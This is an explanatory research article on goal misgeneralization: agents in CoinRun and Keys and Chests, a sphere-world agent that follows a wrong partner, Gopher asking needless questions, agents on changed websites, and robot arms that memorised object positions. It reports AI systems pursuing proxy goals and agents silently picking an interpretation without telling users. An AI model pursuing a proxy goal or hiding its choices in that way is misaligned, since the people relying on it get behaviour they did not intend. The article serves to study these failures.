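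The clearest early evidence that exceptions in training can help comes from CoinRun, the platform game where the coin is normally at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. They recorded a goal error if the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and a capability failure if it died or got stuck. Goal errors dropped sharply at 2%, as mentioned earlier, and generally became less common as the share rose further.

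Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and ten random starts. When they made the coin invisible, the agent trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same as before, so it evidently collected coins in the test levels only by accident. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Training therefore didn't have to include every coin position, though this may depend on the game.

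Without exceptions, the result may depend on chance. In another test, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, which suggests that it had learned the colour and not the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a simpler version in which changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could switch the preference from colour to shape. About one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way. If Keys and Chests is similar, testing one trained agent may be of little use in predicting how another agent trained on the same mazes will behave.

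### Training on the mazes with the largest shortfall

A designer who knows about surplus keys can add suitable mazes to the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax-regret training, which is meant for designers who don't know which exceptions matter. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and training tries to make that regret as small as possible rather than maximise the average return.

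Suppose 1% of levels distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, and an agent that follows the proxy loses 0.8 on each of them. Its average return is 0.008 below the best possible, so standard training may stop there. The adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the agent's regret is 0.8, so training would have to continue.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels. If the agent sees only part of the level, there may be no policy that is optimal everywhere, and the guarantee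 can be weaker.

The theorem guarantees a high return, which is slightly different from guaranteeing that the agent pursues the intended goal. The detour for two surplus keys in the corridor lowers the return by about 1.2%, so with ε at 2% an agent could take this detour and still satisfy the theorem. This seems acceptable if only lost return matters, but less so if the detours cause harm that the reward doesn't measure.

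Their own version of Keys and Chests puts a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze. Ordinary mazes have three keys and ten chests, and exceptional ones have ten keys and three chests. If everything is within reach, the mouse can open three chests in either kind of maze. A run ends when it has opened three chests or after 128 steps. The discount factor is again 0.999, so a chest opened on the last step is still worth 88% of one opened on the first. A large drop in return must therefore come mostly from chests that the mouse never opened.

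The numbers of keys and chests only approximately determine whether a maze reveals that an agent values keys for themselves. In an ordinary maze with three keys and ten chests, such an agent may still collect keys earlier than it should. In one of the exceptions, with ten keys and three chests, all the keys may happen to lie on the way to the chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and classify the mazes by these numbers alone.

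They trained agents with the share of exceptions ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested them on the exceptions. ACCEL, the regret-based method with the most freedom, stores the levels where it estimates that the agent's regret is largest. It trains the agent on these levels and adds slightly altered copies to the store. In the main experiments, the alterations could move walls, keys or chests but not change the number of keys or chests.

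| Training method | Source of the best possible return | Result in Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed mix | not needed | too many keys until about 10% of mazes were exceptions |
| ACCEL | exact calculation | good results even with 1 exception in 100,000 |
| ACCEL | best return so far in that maze | worse than standard training |

The agents that scored badly on the exceptions still did well in ordinary mazes. In the exceptions they carried more keys on average, which suggests that they were collecting keys they didn't need.

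The failure in the last row is a serious limitation, because regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside a small game. Even here, the calculation required checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each maze. The alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with the best it has achieved in the same maze. Suppose the agent always opens one chest out of three in a maze with ten keys. Its best and current returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0 when its true regret is about 2. In an ordinary maze where its return varies between 1 and 3, the estimate is positive. The agent therefore keeps training on the ordinary maze, and the method drops the ten-key maze that would have corrected it.

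Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a similar explanation. Chests are scarce in the exceptions, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. This version of the method can detect the mistake only if the agent sometimes avoids it. They suggest training a second agent to estimate the best possible return, which could help if the second agent doesn't make the same mistake.

Two simpler alternatives did not work well. The first was to have the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, which favours impossible levels that teach the agent nothing. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels in the game with cheese in a corner were unsolvable, and agents trained this way in Keys and Chests did badly even in ordinary mazes. The second was to train for longer. This helped slightly in a game where a dish usually marks the cheese, but when exceptions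 were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of standard training still gave worse results than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Even with a perfect estimate of regret, the method needs access to the exceptions and a correct reward in them. One version of ACCEL could create exceptions by choosing at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. As in the cheese game, it filled its store with them even when the original training mazes contained none. But this worked because the researchers had already let the method change the ratio of keys to chests.

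## Coloured spheres: visiting in the right order or following a partner

Koch and colleagues built Keys and Chests to bring out a mistake, so it provides little evidence about whether such mistakes occur when nobody is looking for them. An unplanned example comes from DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, where Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to pick up a task by watching a partner in the same simulated world. They describe this work in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain that they had not designed the goal misgeneralization they found in this agent.

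### The task and the partner

The agent moves around a square 3D world with bumpy ground, obstacles to walk around and barriers to jump over. The world also contains coloured spheres, usually four or five. At the start of each run, the simulation places the spheres at random and draws a new visiting order, which is hidden from the agent. The agent's task is to keep cycling through the spheres in that order, in either direction, until the run ends.

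The agent always earns a point for the first sphere it visits. After that, it earns a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the wrong sphere were its first. The neural network that controls the agent receives the previous step's reward as an input, so its input shows when the agent has just made a mistake.

A random order is correct only one time in three with four spheres and one time in 12 with five, so guessing is a poor strategy. During training, the agent has a partner called the expert, a scripted bot that is given the correct order. The expert appears and disappears at random, at first about every 90 steps in a run of 1,800, so the agent does best if it remembers what the expert did.

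The reward does not depend on staying close to the expert, but agents are also trained to predict where the expert is relative to them. Agents trained without this prediction objective ignored the expert and scored nothing. Agents trained without an expert also scored nothing, because they learned to avoid the spheres.

### What the agent could have learned

An agent that only followed its partner would stop scoring when the partner disappeared. This one went on scoring well for several periods of 900 steps after the expert had left for good, so it must remember something. That leaves three accounts of its behaviour:

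- **Right order.** The agent aims for the order that earns reward and uses the partner as a clue to it. This is the intended goal.
- **Partner's order.** The agent follows the partner and, when alone, visits the spheres in the order the partner did.
- **Partner's path.** The agent follows the partner and, when alone, returns to the places where the partner went.

| Situation | In training? | Right order | Partner's order | Partner's path |
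|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert visible | yes | go with the expert | go with the expert | go with the expert |
| Expert gone, spheres in the same places | yes | repeat the route | repeat the route | repeat the route |
| Partner visits in a wrong order | no | leave the partner after some penalties | stay with the partner | stay with the partner |
| Expert gone, spheres moved | no | same order, new places | same order, new places | old places |

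Training could not separate these accounts, because the expert was never wrong about the order and the spheres never moved during a run. A test of copying by Bhoopchand and colleagues could not separate them either. In 1,000 trials, the expert went round in one of the two rewarded directions, and every lap the agent completed correctly was in the expert's direction. This result is strong evidence that the agent got its information from the expert, but all three accounts predict it.

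The last two rows of the table test different things. Pairing the agent with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order tests whether the agent pursues the reward or follows the partner. Moving the spheres tests whether it remembers an order or a set of places. An agent that pursues the reward could still remember the route as a set of places.

### A partner that is always wrong

Rohin Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent with three kinds of partner: the expert, a bot that acted randomly, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They used worlds 32 metres across with five spheres and obstacles, and ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. The partner stayed for the whole run.

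The agent typically visited the spheres in the right order on its first try when paired with an expert. It kept following the anti-expert too, and scored far worse than a random policy. Acting at random or doing nothing usually gives a total score of 0 or 1.

An agent that follows a partner in the wrong order quickly loses points. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the partner visits A, C, E, B, D. The agent earns one point for A and loses four on the rest of the first lap, which totals −3. It then loses five points on each further lap, whereas it would earn five per lap by following the expert.

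The same penalties would have been enough to work out the correct order. Because the agent starts afresh after each mistake, a penalty for going from A to C means that A and C are not neighbours in the order. The next two penalties rule out C and E, and then E and B, as neighbours. That leaves C between B and D, and E between A and D, so only the correct order remains. An agent that reasoned from its rewards would need to follow this partner for three moves, the same number as with an expert.

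The original experiments had already produced similar behaviour in individual runs. In one, the bot showed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following the bot. In another, the bot showed an incorrect route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. The second run shows that the problem can persist after the partner is gone.

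These results strongly suggest that the agent was not aiming to visit the spheres in the right order. They are weaker evidence of how often training produces such an agent, because the 100 seeds apparently varied the test worlds and not the training. The example is somewhat more significant because the training was meant to produce a useful skill, not a failure.

### Why the penalties made no difference

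The agent's network does not change after training, so a penalty can affect its behaviour only in ways the network has already learned. In training, the expert always knew the order, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty might be a reason to leave its partner. If it received a penalty while the expert was there, it had probably strayed into a wrong sphere, and the best response was to return to the expert. Training may therefore have taught it to follow more closely after a penalty.

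The agent also had little chance to learn the alternative, which is to try out different orders. This was partly a result of how Bhoopchand and colleagues set the difficulty of training. They measured how much the agent gained from the expert by comparing its score in three kinds of run, with the expert present throughout (A_full), for the first half (A_half) and not at all (A_solo). With E for the expert's own score, the measure is

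½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

| Agent | Expert throughout | Expert for half | Alone | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows but does not remember | E | E/2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | E | E | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order without help | E | E | E | 0 |

In a small, empty world with four spheres and a fixed level of difficulty, an agent went through all three stages, learning first to follow, then to remember, and finally to test possible orders for itself. After that, it no longer needed the expert and outperformed it. For the main agent, the researchers made the worlds harder when the measure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. They did this to keep the agent dependent on the expert, because they wanted to study learning from others. They describe the final stage as a promising subject for later work.

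An agent that had reached the final stage might have coped better with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, because it would have had something else to try. But it too would have met only partners that used the right order, so it might still have followed.

The main agent's dependence on the expert raises doubt about whether this is goal misgeneralization. The agent could not solve the task in the example run without a partner, so perhaps it would have preferred the right order but had no way of finding it. The definition that Rohin Shah and colleagues use requires the agent to have the capabilities that the intended goal needs. A little extra training with unreliable partners would be a good way to check whether it does. But inability can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that cared about its score and could not find the order would do better to stop visiting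 spheres, as the agents trained without an expert had learned to do.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a unit in the agent's memory that becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere. A penalty weakened this activity when the agent was alone but not when the partner was present, as one would expect if the partner's presence outweighed the reward. This is limited evidence, because it comes from a few example runs and doesn't show that the unit influences where the agent goes.

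As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including erratic ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Such partners would serve the same purpose as mazes with surplus keys. They would help only if the agent could also find the order without an expert, or at least recognise when it should stop.

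### Turning the agent's view upside down

Rohin Shah and colleagues contrast the anti-expert with another change, in which they flipped the agent's observations vertically. The agent then got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they count as a capability failure.

The difference arises because flipping the view breaks the link between what the agent detects and how it has to move, while replacing the expert leaves that link intact. The agent relies on this link for every part of the task. With the expert replaced, it can still get past obstacles, keep track of its partner and reach the spheres, but it uses these skills to collect penalties. An agent that is stuck scores about 0 points, so in this game the agent scores much lower when it keeps its skills than when it loses them.

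### Order or path

Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not settle whether the agent remembers an order of spheres or a path through places. They propose moving the spheres when the expert disappears but keeping the order the same. An agent that remembers the order should then go to the spheres' new places, while one that remembers the path should go to the old ones.

The distinction affects what the method could be used for. The researchers imagine a kitchen robot that adapts quickly when someone moves the spoons, but a robot that had memorised places would reach to where the spoons used to be.

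The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), repeats the admission and the proposal almost word for word, but neither the article nor its supplement reports running the test. The anti-expert test can't replace it, because the spheres stayed where they were and the partner never left, so the agent did not have to rely on its memory.

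Some of the existing results count against the most literal kind of path memory, where the agent retraces the expert's exact steps. The agent could learn from a human player, whose path varied from lap to lap, and could recall the route when the researchers added up to 30% noise to the bot's movements. But an agent that remembered only five places and their order would do this just as well as one that remembered five colours.

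If the experimenter moved all the spheres to empty ground, an agent that remembered places would walk around touching nothing, and an observer could mistake this for a capability failure, as with the blocked doorway in the maze. Swapping two of the five spheres would give a clearer result. An agent that remembered the order would still earn five points a lap. One that remembered the places would enter the spheres in a partly wrong order, gaining three points and losing two on each lap.

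The test also needs a control, because spheres never moved during a run in training and the swap itself might confuse the agent. The experimenter could make the same swap while the expert was still leading the way to the new positions. If the agent followed the expert after the swap but went to the old positions when left alone, it was probably relying on memory.

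## Arithmetic dialogues: a language model that asks a needless question

The agent in the sphere world learned to follow a partner over a long period of training. A language model can pick up a procedure much faster, from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it responds. This is called few-shot or in-context learning. The examples serve as demonstrations, and the model has to infer from them what to do with the next case, without any change to its network.

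Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten short dialogues in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as q + f. The computer asks for q, then for f, and then gives the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns, and some also included a number.

### When to stop asking

At least three decompositions fit these dialogues. Each ends with giving the answer, but they differ in what has to happen first:

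- **All values known.** The computer answers once it knows every value. This is the intended procedure.
- **At least one question.** The computer answers once it knows every value and has asked something.
- **Two questions.** The computer answers once it has asked two questions.

| Unknowns | In the examples? | All values known | At least one question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | answer at once | 1 question | 2 questions |
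| 1 | no | 1 question | 1 question | 2 questions |
| 2 | yes | 2 questions | 2 questions | 2 questions |
| 3 | no | 3 questions | 3 questions | 2 questions |

Gopher handled expressions with one and three unknowns correctly, which counts against the third decomposition but doesn't distinguish between the first two. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. It also asked for the value of 8 in 9 − 8 and of 2 in −5 + 2, then answered both correctly. The first two decompositions differ much as "the can is full" and "the tap has run into the can" do in the watering example. An eleventh dialogue with no unknowns would have fitted only the intended procedure.

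For each number of unknowns, the researchers generated 100 prompts with different examples and measured the probability that Gopher would continue with a question or with an answer. The paper plots these probabilities but doesn't list the values. In their summary for DeepMind, Rohin Shah and colleagues write that the model always asked at least one question. The result therefore doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of examples, but it comes from a single model.

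The needless question also comes from a test designed to produce it. A companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, recounts the researchers' search for a task in which a model might come to treat gathering information as valuable for its own sake. The arithmetic dialogues worked immediately, but many other ideas failed. For example, the researchers expected a model used to summarising news to invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed strange rather than directed at a goal.

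A reader objected in the comments that it is awkward to speak of a language model's goals, and that the needless question was faulty pattern-matching. Pattern-matching may well have produced the question, since the computer's first reply in all ten dialogues is a question. But the behavior can also count as goal misgeneralization, because the definitions given earlier don't depend on the mechanism.

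### The written instruction

Before giving examples, the prompt described a computer that can evaluate expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asks for any unknown values, and gives the answer once it has them all. The description favours the intended procedure and even mentions the case that went wrong, but it doesn't explicitly rule out an extra question.

An experiment by Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) suggests why the instruction had so little effect. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, they gave two GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, all the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either the opinion or the topic. They then tested the models on cases for which the two rules give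 different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

One of the models was a base model, which had learned only to predict text. The other had also had training in following instructions. The table shows how often each applied the intended rule, averaged over several data sets. The usual rule is the one the data set was made for, such as whether a comment is toxic, and the alternative is a feature such as length. (The averages for the usual rule leave out the film and restaurant reviews, where both models already strongly preferred it.)

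| Prompt | Usual rule, base model | Usual rule, instruction-trained | Alternative, base model | Alternative, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| With a written instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| With a reason after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| With some examples that separate the rules | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

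The instruction made almost no difference to the base model, but separating examples helped it considerably. Gopher was also a base model, so a dialogue with no unknowns would probably have helped more than a clearer instruction. It might also have helped to include a reason, for instance by having the computer say before each answer that it now knew every value. Nobody seems to have tried either change.

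Instructions worked better on the model trained to follow them, but they still raised its use of the alternative rule only to 54.7%. Where that model had a strong preference, such as for opinion over punctuation, neither an instruction nor examples that separated the two rules overcame it. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages don't show how well current models follow an instruction that conflicts with their examples.

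### Ambiguous and separating examples

More recent work supports the idea that a few separating examples largely determine which rule a model follows. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examines the internals of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, as it changes present-tense verbs to the past tense. Some verbs, such as "put", are the same in both tenses, so examples with them fit "give the past tense" and "copy the word" equally well. When the prompt included such examples, the model's mistakes were mostly copies of the verb it was given.

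The researchers then replaced the signals that pass from particular examples to the point where the model produces its answer. Replacing signals from ambiguous examples had little effect on accuracy, but replacing those from unambiguous examples reduced it drastically. Information about the task evidently reached the answer mainly through the verbs that change. Gopher's prompt had no equivalent of those verbs.

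*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares the two kinds of example in models labelled 30B and 235B. For each of two tasks, the researchers made one set of ten examples that several rules could explain and another ten that pointed more strongly to a single rule. They put two, four or eight examples from one set in each prompt and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Both models were more accurate with the second set, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. This is roughly what the Bayesian argument from the watering example predicts.

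Ambiguous examples can mislead a model even when each one is correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that a model uses the whole set of examples to infer both what kind of input to expect and what to do with it. After seeing ten expressions with two unknowns, a model may expect that there will always be something to ask about.

### Questions from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the arithmetic test, so we don't know how current models would respond to the same ten dialogues. The closest tests concern missing information, and they mostly find the opposite mistake, which is failing to ask a necessary question.

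*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with one value missing and had them choose a question from a list that also included "no question needed". On equations, OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly 98% of the time. But a value was always missing, so "no question needed" was never correct, and the score doesn't measure whether a model would ask needlessly.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve the complete ones and reply "not sure" to the rest. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model replied "not sure" to only 0.7% to 4.6% of the incomplete problems and answered the others.

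*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the equations to several missing values and found that modern models solve nearly all of them. On harder logic problems, however, the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always recognised that something was missing but often misjudged how much. When two values were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They also tended to stop asking too soon. The logic problems all had between one and four missing values, so they too leave out the case that Gopher got wrong, in which nothing is missing.

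Agents that carry out longer tasks still ask needless questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026) reports that data-science agents asked many on fully specified tasks when the prompt allowed questions freely. Some asked for information already in the prompt or the data, much like asking what 6 is. A more cautious prompt greatly reduced these questions but also suppressed necessary ones, and the agents often chose an interpretation without telling the user.

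*PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for simulated users, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated. Some questions about stated requirements weren't mistakes, because some users had asked to review actions first and the agents were mostly checking with them. On information tasks, which had most of the omitted requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%.

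Models also differ widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These agent studies show that both mistakes persist, but none traces the behaviour to examples in the prompt, so the cause may differ from Gopher's.

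### Skills from recorded computer use

The same ambiguity arises when an agent learns a procedure from a recording of someone using a computer. Suppose the recording shows a person selecting a title and pressing Ctrl+B. The subgoal could be "the title is bold" or "Ctrl+B has been pressed". If the next title is already bold, an agent with the first subgoal leaves it alone, while one with the second presses Ctrl+B and removes the bold.

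*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) studied how to present such recordings to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, using 85 Google Slides tasks that each had a recorded demonstration. The model received either no demonstration, a flat list of actions, or the same actions grouped under named subgoals. A program divided the recording wherever the user moved to a new part of the screen or switched to a different type of action.

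| Demonstration | 43 vaguely described tasks | 42 precisely described tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 85.7–88.1% in every condition |
| Flat list | 86.0% | same range |
| Grouped into subgoals | 90.7% | same range |

Grouping was significantly better than no demonstration on the vague tasks (p = 0.031). It beat the flat list by only two tasks out of 43, too few to establish that grouping itself helps. The precise descriptions made demonstrations unnecessary, presumably because they already supplied what the model would otherwise have had to infer.

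Xing and colleagues also tried stating what had to be true before and after each subgoal, such as "title text is bold", and found no measurable benefit. But they tested the model on the same task that was demonstrated, so the test couldn't show whether these conditions would help with a title that was already bold, where they would be most useful.

*Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns recordings into written skills for other agents. Its rules require each skill to contain stable decisions, ordering constraints, stop conditions and completion checks instead of a replay of the recording. This is sensible, but a recording in which every step was necessary doesn't show when to skip one. The agent that uses the skill never sees the recording, so it can't reconsider a stop condition that the writer guessed wrongly.

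### Skills on changed websites

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) let agents learn skills on one version of a website, then tested them on that version and a changed one, using 355 tasks on GitLab, Magento and WordPress. They also altered the pages' layout and underlying code, or added pop-ups that blocked the agent's clicks. The results below are for ASI, a method that turns successful runs into small programs that an agent can call.

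| Condition | Success, original version | Success, changed version | Skill calls per task, original | Skill calls per task, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 53.7% | 41.8% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Altered pages | 48.8% | 33.2% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Pop-ups | 24.4% | 15.8% | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Faulty skills can't account for most of these large drops. On the changed site with pop-ups, the agent called a learned skill only about once in every 20 tasks, so it usually failed without using one. A program's failure to click a button behind a pop-up is also a capability failure, unlike Gopher's needless question.

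Chen and colleagues kept the skills the same but had the agent check which actions were possible on the current page before choosing one. With GPT-5 mini, this raised average success from 37.9% to 41.3%. Such a check can catch a step that has become impossible, but it may miss one that has become pointless, because it is always possible to ask "What's 6?"

*Beyond Domains* (2026) points to a case closer to Gopher's. Its method for reusing skills across websites works less well on pages that look alike but require different steps. The resemblance gives an agent good reason to think that the old procedure still applies.

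### Letting the user choose

People who demonstrate a task may not realise how much their demonstrations leave unspecified. In the user study for *ALLOY* (2025), a system that builds workflows from demonstrations, one participant preferred demonstrating because it felt intuitive and reassured them that the system wasn't messing up. Another wanted the system to draft a rough workflow for the user to adjust. The second approach is safer, because a user who sees "ask at least one question" in the draft can delete it.

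*ValiAssist* (2026), which presents a tool for checking feedback on students' programs, describes how earlier systems handle ambiguity in a user's examples. Some rank all the programs that fit the examples, while others show previews or ask for confirmation. In ValiAssist, an instructor corrects one piece of feedback and the system infers a rule for correcting others. The correction shows what to change but not when, so the instructor inspects the cases where the inferred rule would apply.

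In *Dango* (2025), a system for cleaning up tables, a language model examines the user's edits and asks multiple-choice questions if their purpose is unclear. If the model doesn't detect the ambiguity, it skips the questions and summarises its guess at what the user wants. Users' answers can also conflict with the task, as 9% of the simulated users' answers did in *PersonaCUABench*. The agents scored 0.14 on average in those cases and 0.29 in the other cases where they asked. On the same tasks, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse.

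## Robot arms tested with moved objects

Like a recording of computer use, a recording of a robot arm doesn't show what each movement was for. Many current arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, train it on large collections of robot recordings, and finish with imitation learning on demonstrations of the target tasks.

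The most common test for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single arm. It has 130 tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, each with 50 human demonstrations. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) notes that all 50 demonstrations of a task have almost the same layout. The standard test repeats 40 of the tasks and shifts the objects so little that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference visually imperceptible.

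### Object or place

If the salad dressing is in the same spot in every demonstration, the first step could be either "grasp the named object" or "move to that spot and close the gripper".

| Situation | In the demonstrations? | Named object | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle in its usual place | yes | grasp the bottle | grasp the bottle |
| Bottle moved | no | go to the new place | go to the old place |
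| Bottle removed | no | nothing to grasp | close the gripper on air |
| Soup can in the bottle's place | no | leave the can alone | grasp the can |
| Instruction names another object in the scene | no | grasp that object | grasp the bottle |

This resembles the question of whether the agent in the sphere world remembered an order or a path. A few demonstrations with the bottle moved 20 cm to the left would have distinguished between the two explanations.

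### Tests with moved, missing and replaced objects

Zhou and colleagues built the LIBERO-PRO benchmark by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO's tasks. They tested OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and two smaller models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. All three score above 90% on the standard test. The table shows their average success rates over LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

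| Model | Restyled objects | Reworded instruction | Swapped positions | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |

The first two changes don't alter the layout or the task, so a model that repeats its training movements still succeeds. The third swaps the positions of objects, so the same movements lead to the wrong object.

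Individual runs mostly matched the last column of the earlier table. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd".

They then moved the object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the limits are roughly 14 cm and 28 cm.

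In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove when given each instruction separately. When a single instruction combined the two tasks in that order, the model consistently failed and produced fragments of familiar movements. A demonstration of the first task ends once the bowl is on the stove, so it doesn't show how to continue from there. The model had learned both steps but not the rule for moving from one to the next, which is also part of a decomposition.

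### Which instruction the model received

The near-zero scores on different tasks are harder to interpret than the scores on swapped positions. LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction inside a task's file, but its software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. As Singh and Kanjilal explain, an evaluator who uses the software in the usual way gives the model the old instruction but checks whether it achieved the new goal. A model that followed instructions perfectly would therefore score about zero.

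They could not establish which instruction was used for each leaderboard entry. They cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5, posted in an online discussion, in which success on different tasks was 4% with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Success with the new instruction ranged from 53% on tasks where it identifies a bowl by its location to 10% on tasks where it names a grocery item. So π0.5 sometimes responds to a new instruction, and the leaderboard's 1% is a poor measure of how often.

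Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a *LIBERO-Plus* test by changing the target object in both the instruction and the goal. A scene that had always been paired with "pick up the alphabet soup" was now paired with an instruction to pick up the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the arm carried out the original task. For instance, it put the alphabet soup in the basket when told to put the butter there.

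The soup was still in its usual spot, so this result alone does not show whether the arm was aiming at the soup or at that spot. It could have been aiming at the soup whatever the instruction was. In another test by Fei and colleagues, adding unfamiliar objects to the table lowered success only slightly for five of the models studied, including π0, while moving the target lowered it considerably. A model that recognises its target should cope with both changes, unless it has trouble reaching new positions. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions.

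The models could work without instructions because a LIBERO scene is usually enough to identify the task. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the grocery tasks as it did with instructions. Its success rate dropped significantly only on the longest tasks.

### How a data set ties an object to a place

LIBERO is small, but Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that more data often doesn't remove such ties. They use "shortcut learning" to mean relying on a feature that is irrelevant to the task but goes together with the right action in training. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many groups made separately. The parts of the collection hardly overlap, and each contains little variety because a laboratory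 seldom changes its room or cameras.

In a simulated test, three models trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from another part. The scene evidently influenced their actions more than the instruction did.

A simple case shows how variety and overlap matter. Suppose a data set has two equal halves, and in each half a relevant factor, such as the object, varies independently of an irrelevant one, such as the camera angle. The halves share no objects and no angles. The researchers measure the tie between the factors with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Here it equals

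4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of both factors in both halves, as entropies in bits. With one object and one angle in each half, C is 0 and the tie is complete. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each half, each entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

The tie has become weaker relative to everything else that varies, but it has not gone away, because the camera angle still shows which half a recording comes from. Overlap can remove it. If O measures the overlap, from 0 when the halves share nothing to 4 when they share everything, the tie is at most

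(4 − O) / (C + 4 − O)

which reaches 0 when O is 4. The same reasoning applies if the second factor is the place where an object stands. In a data set where the soup always stands on the left and the butter on the right, C is 0.

Xing, Luo and colleagues checked these predictions in LIBERO. They trained three kinds of policy on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own object positions and range of camera angles, then tested them with object positions from one set and camera angles from the other. More variety within each set and a smaller gap between the sets both generally reduced the models' reliance on the shortcut. The models stopped following the camera angle before they could do the right task, so for a while they did neither.

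When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, one model's success on crossed pairings fell to zero. Counting camera angles alone would therefore be a misleading way to compare the two data sets.

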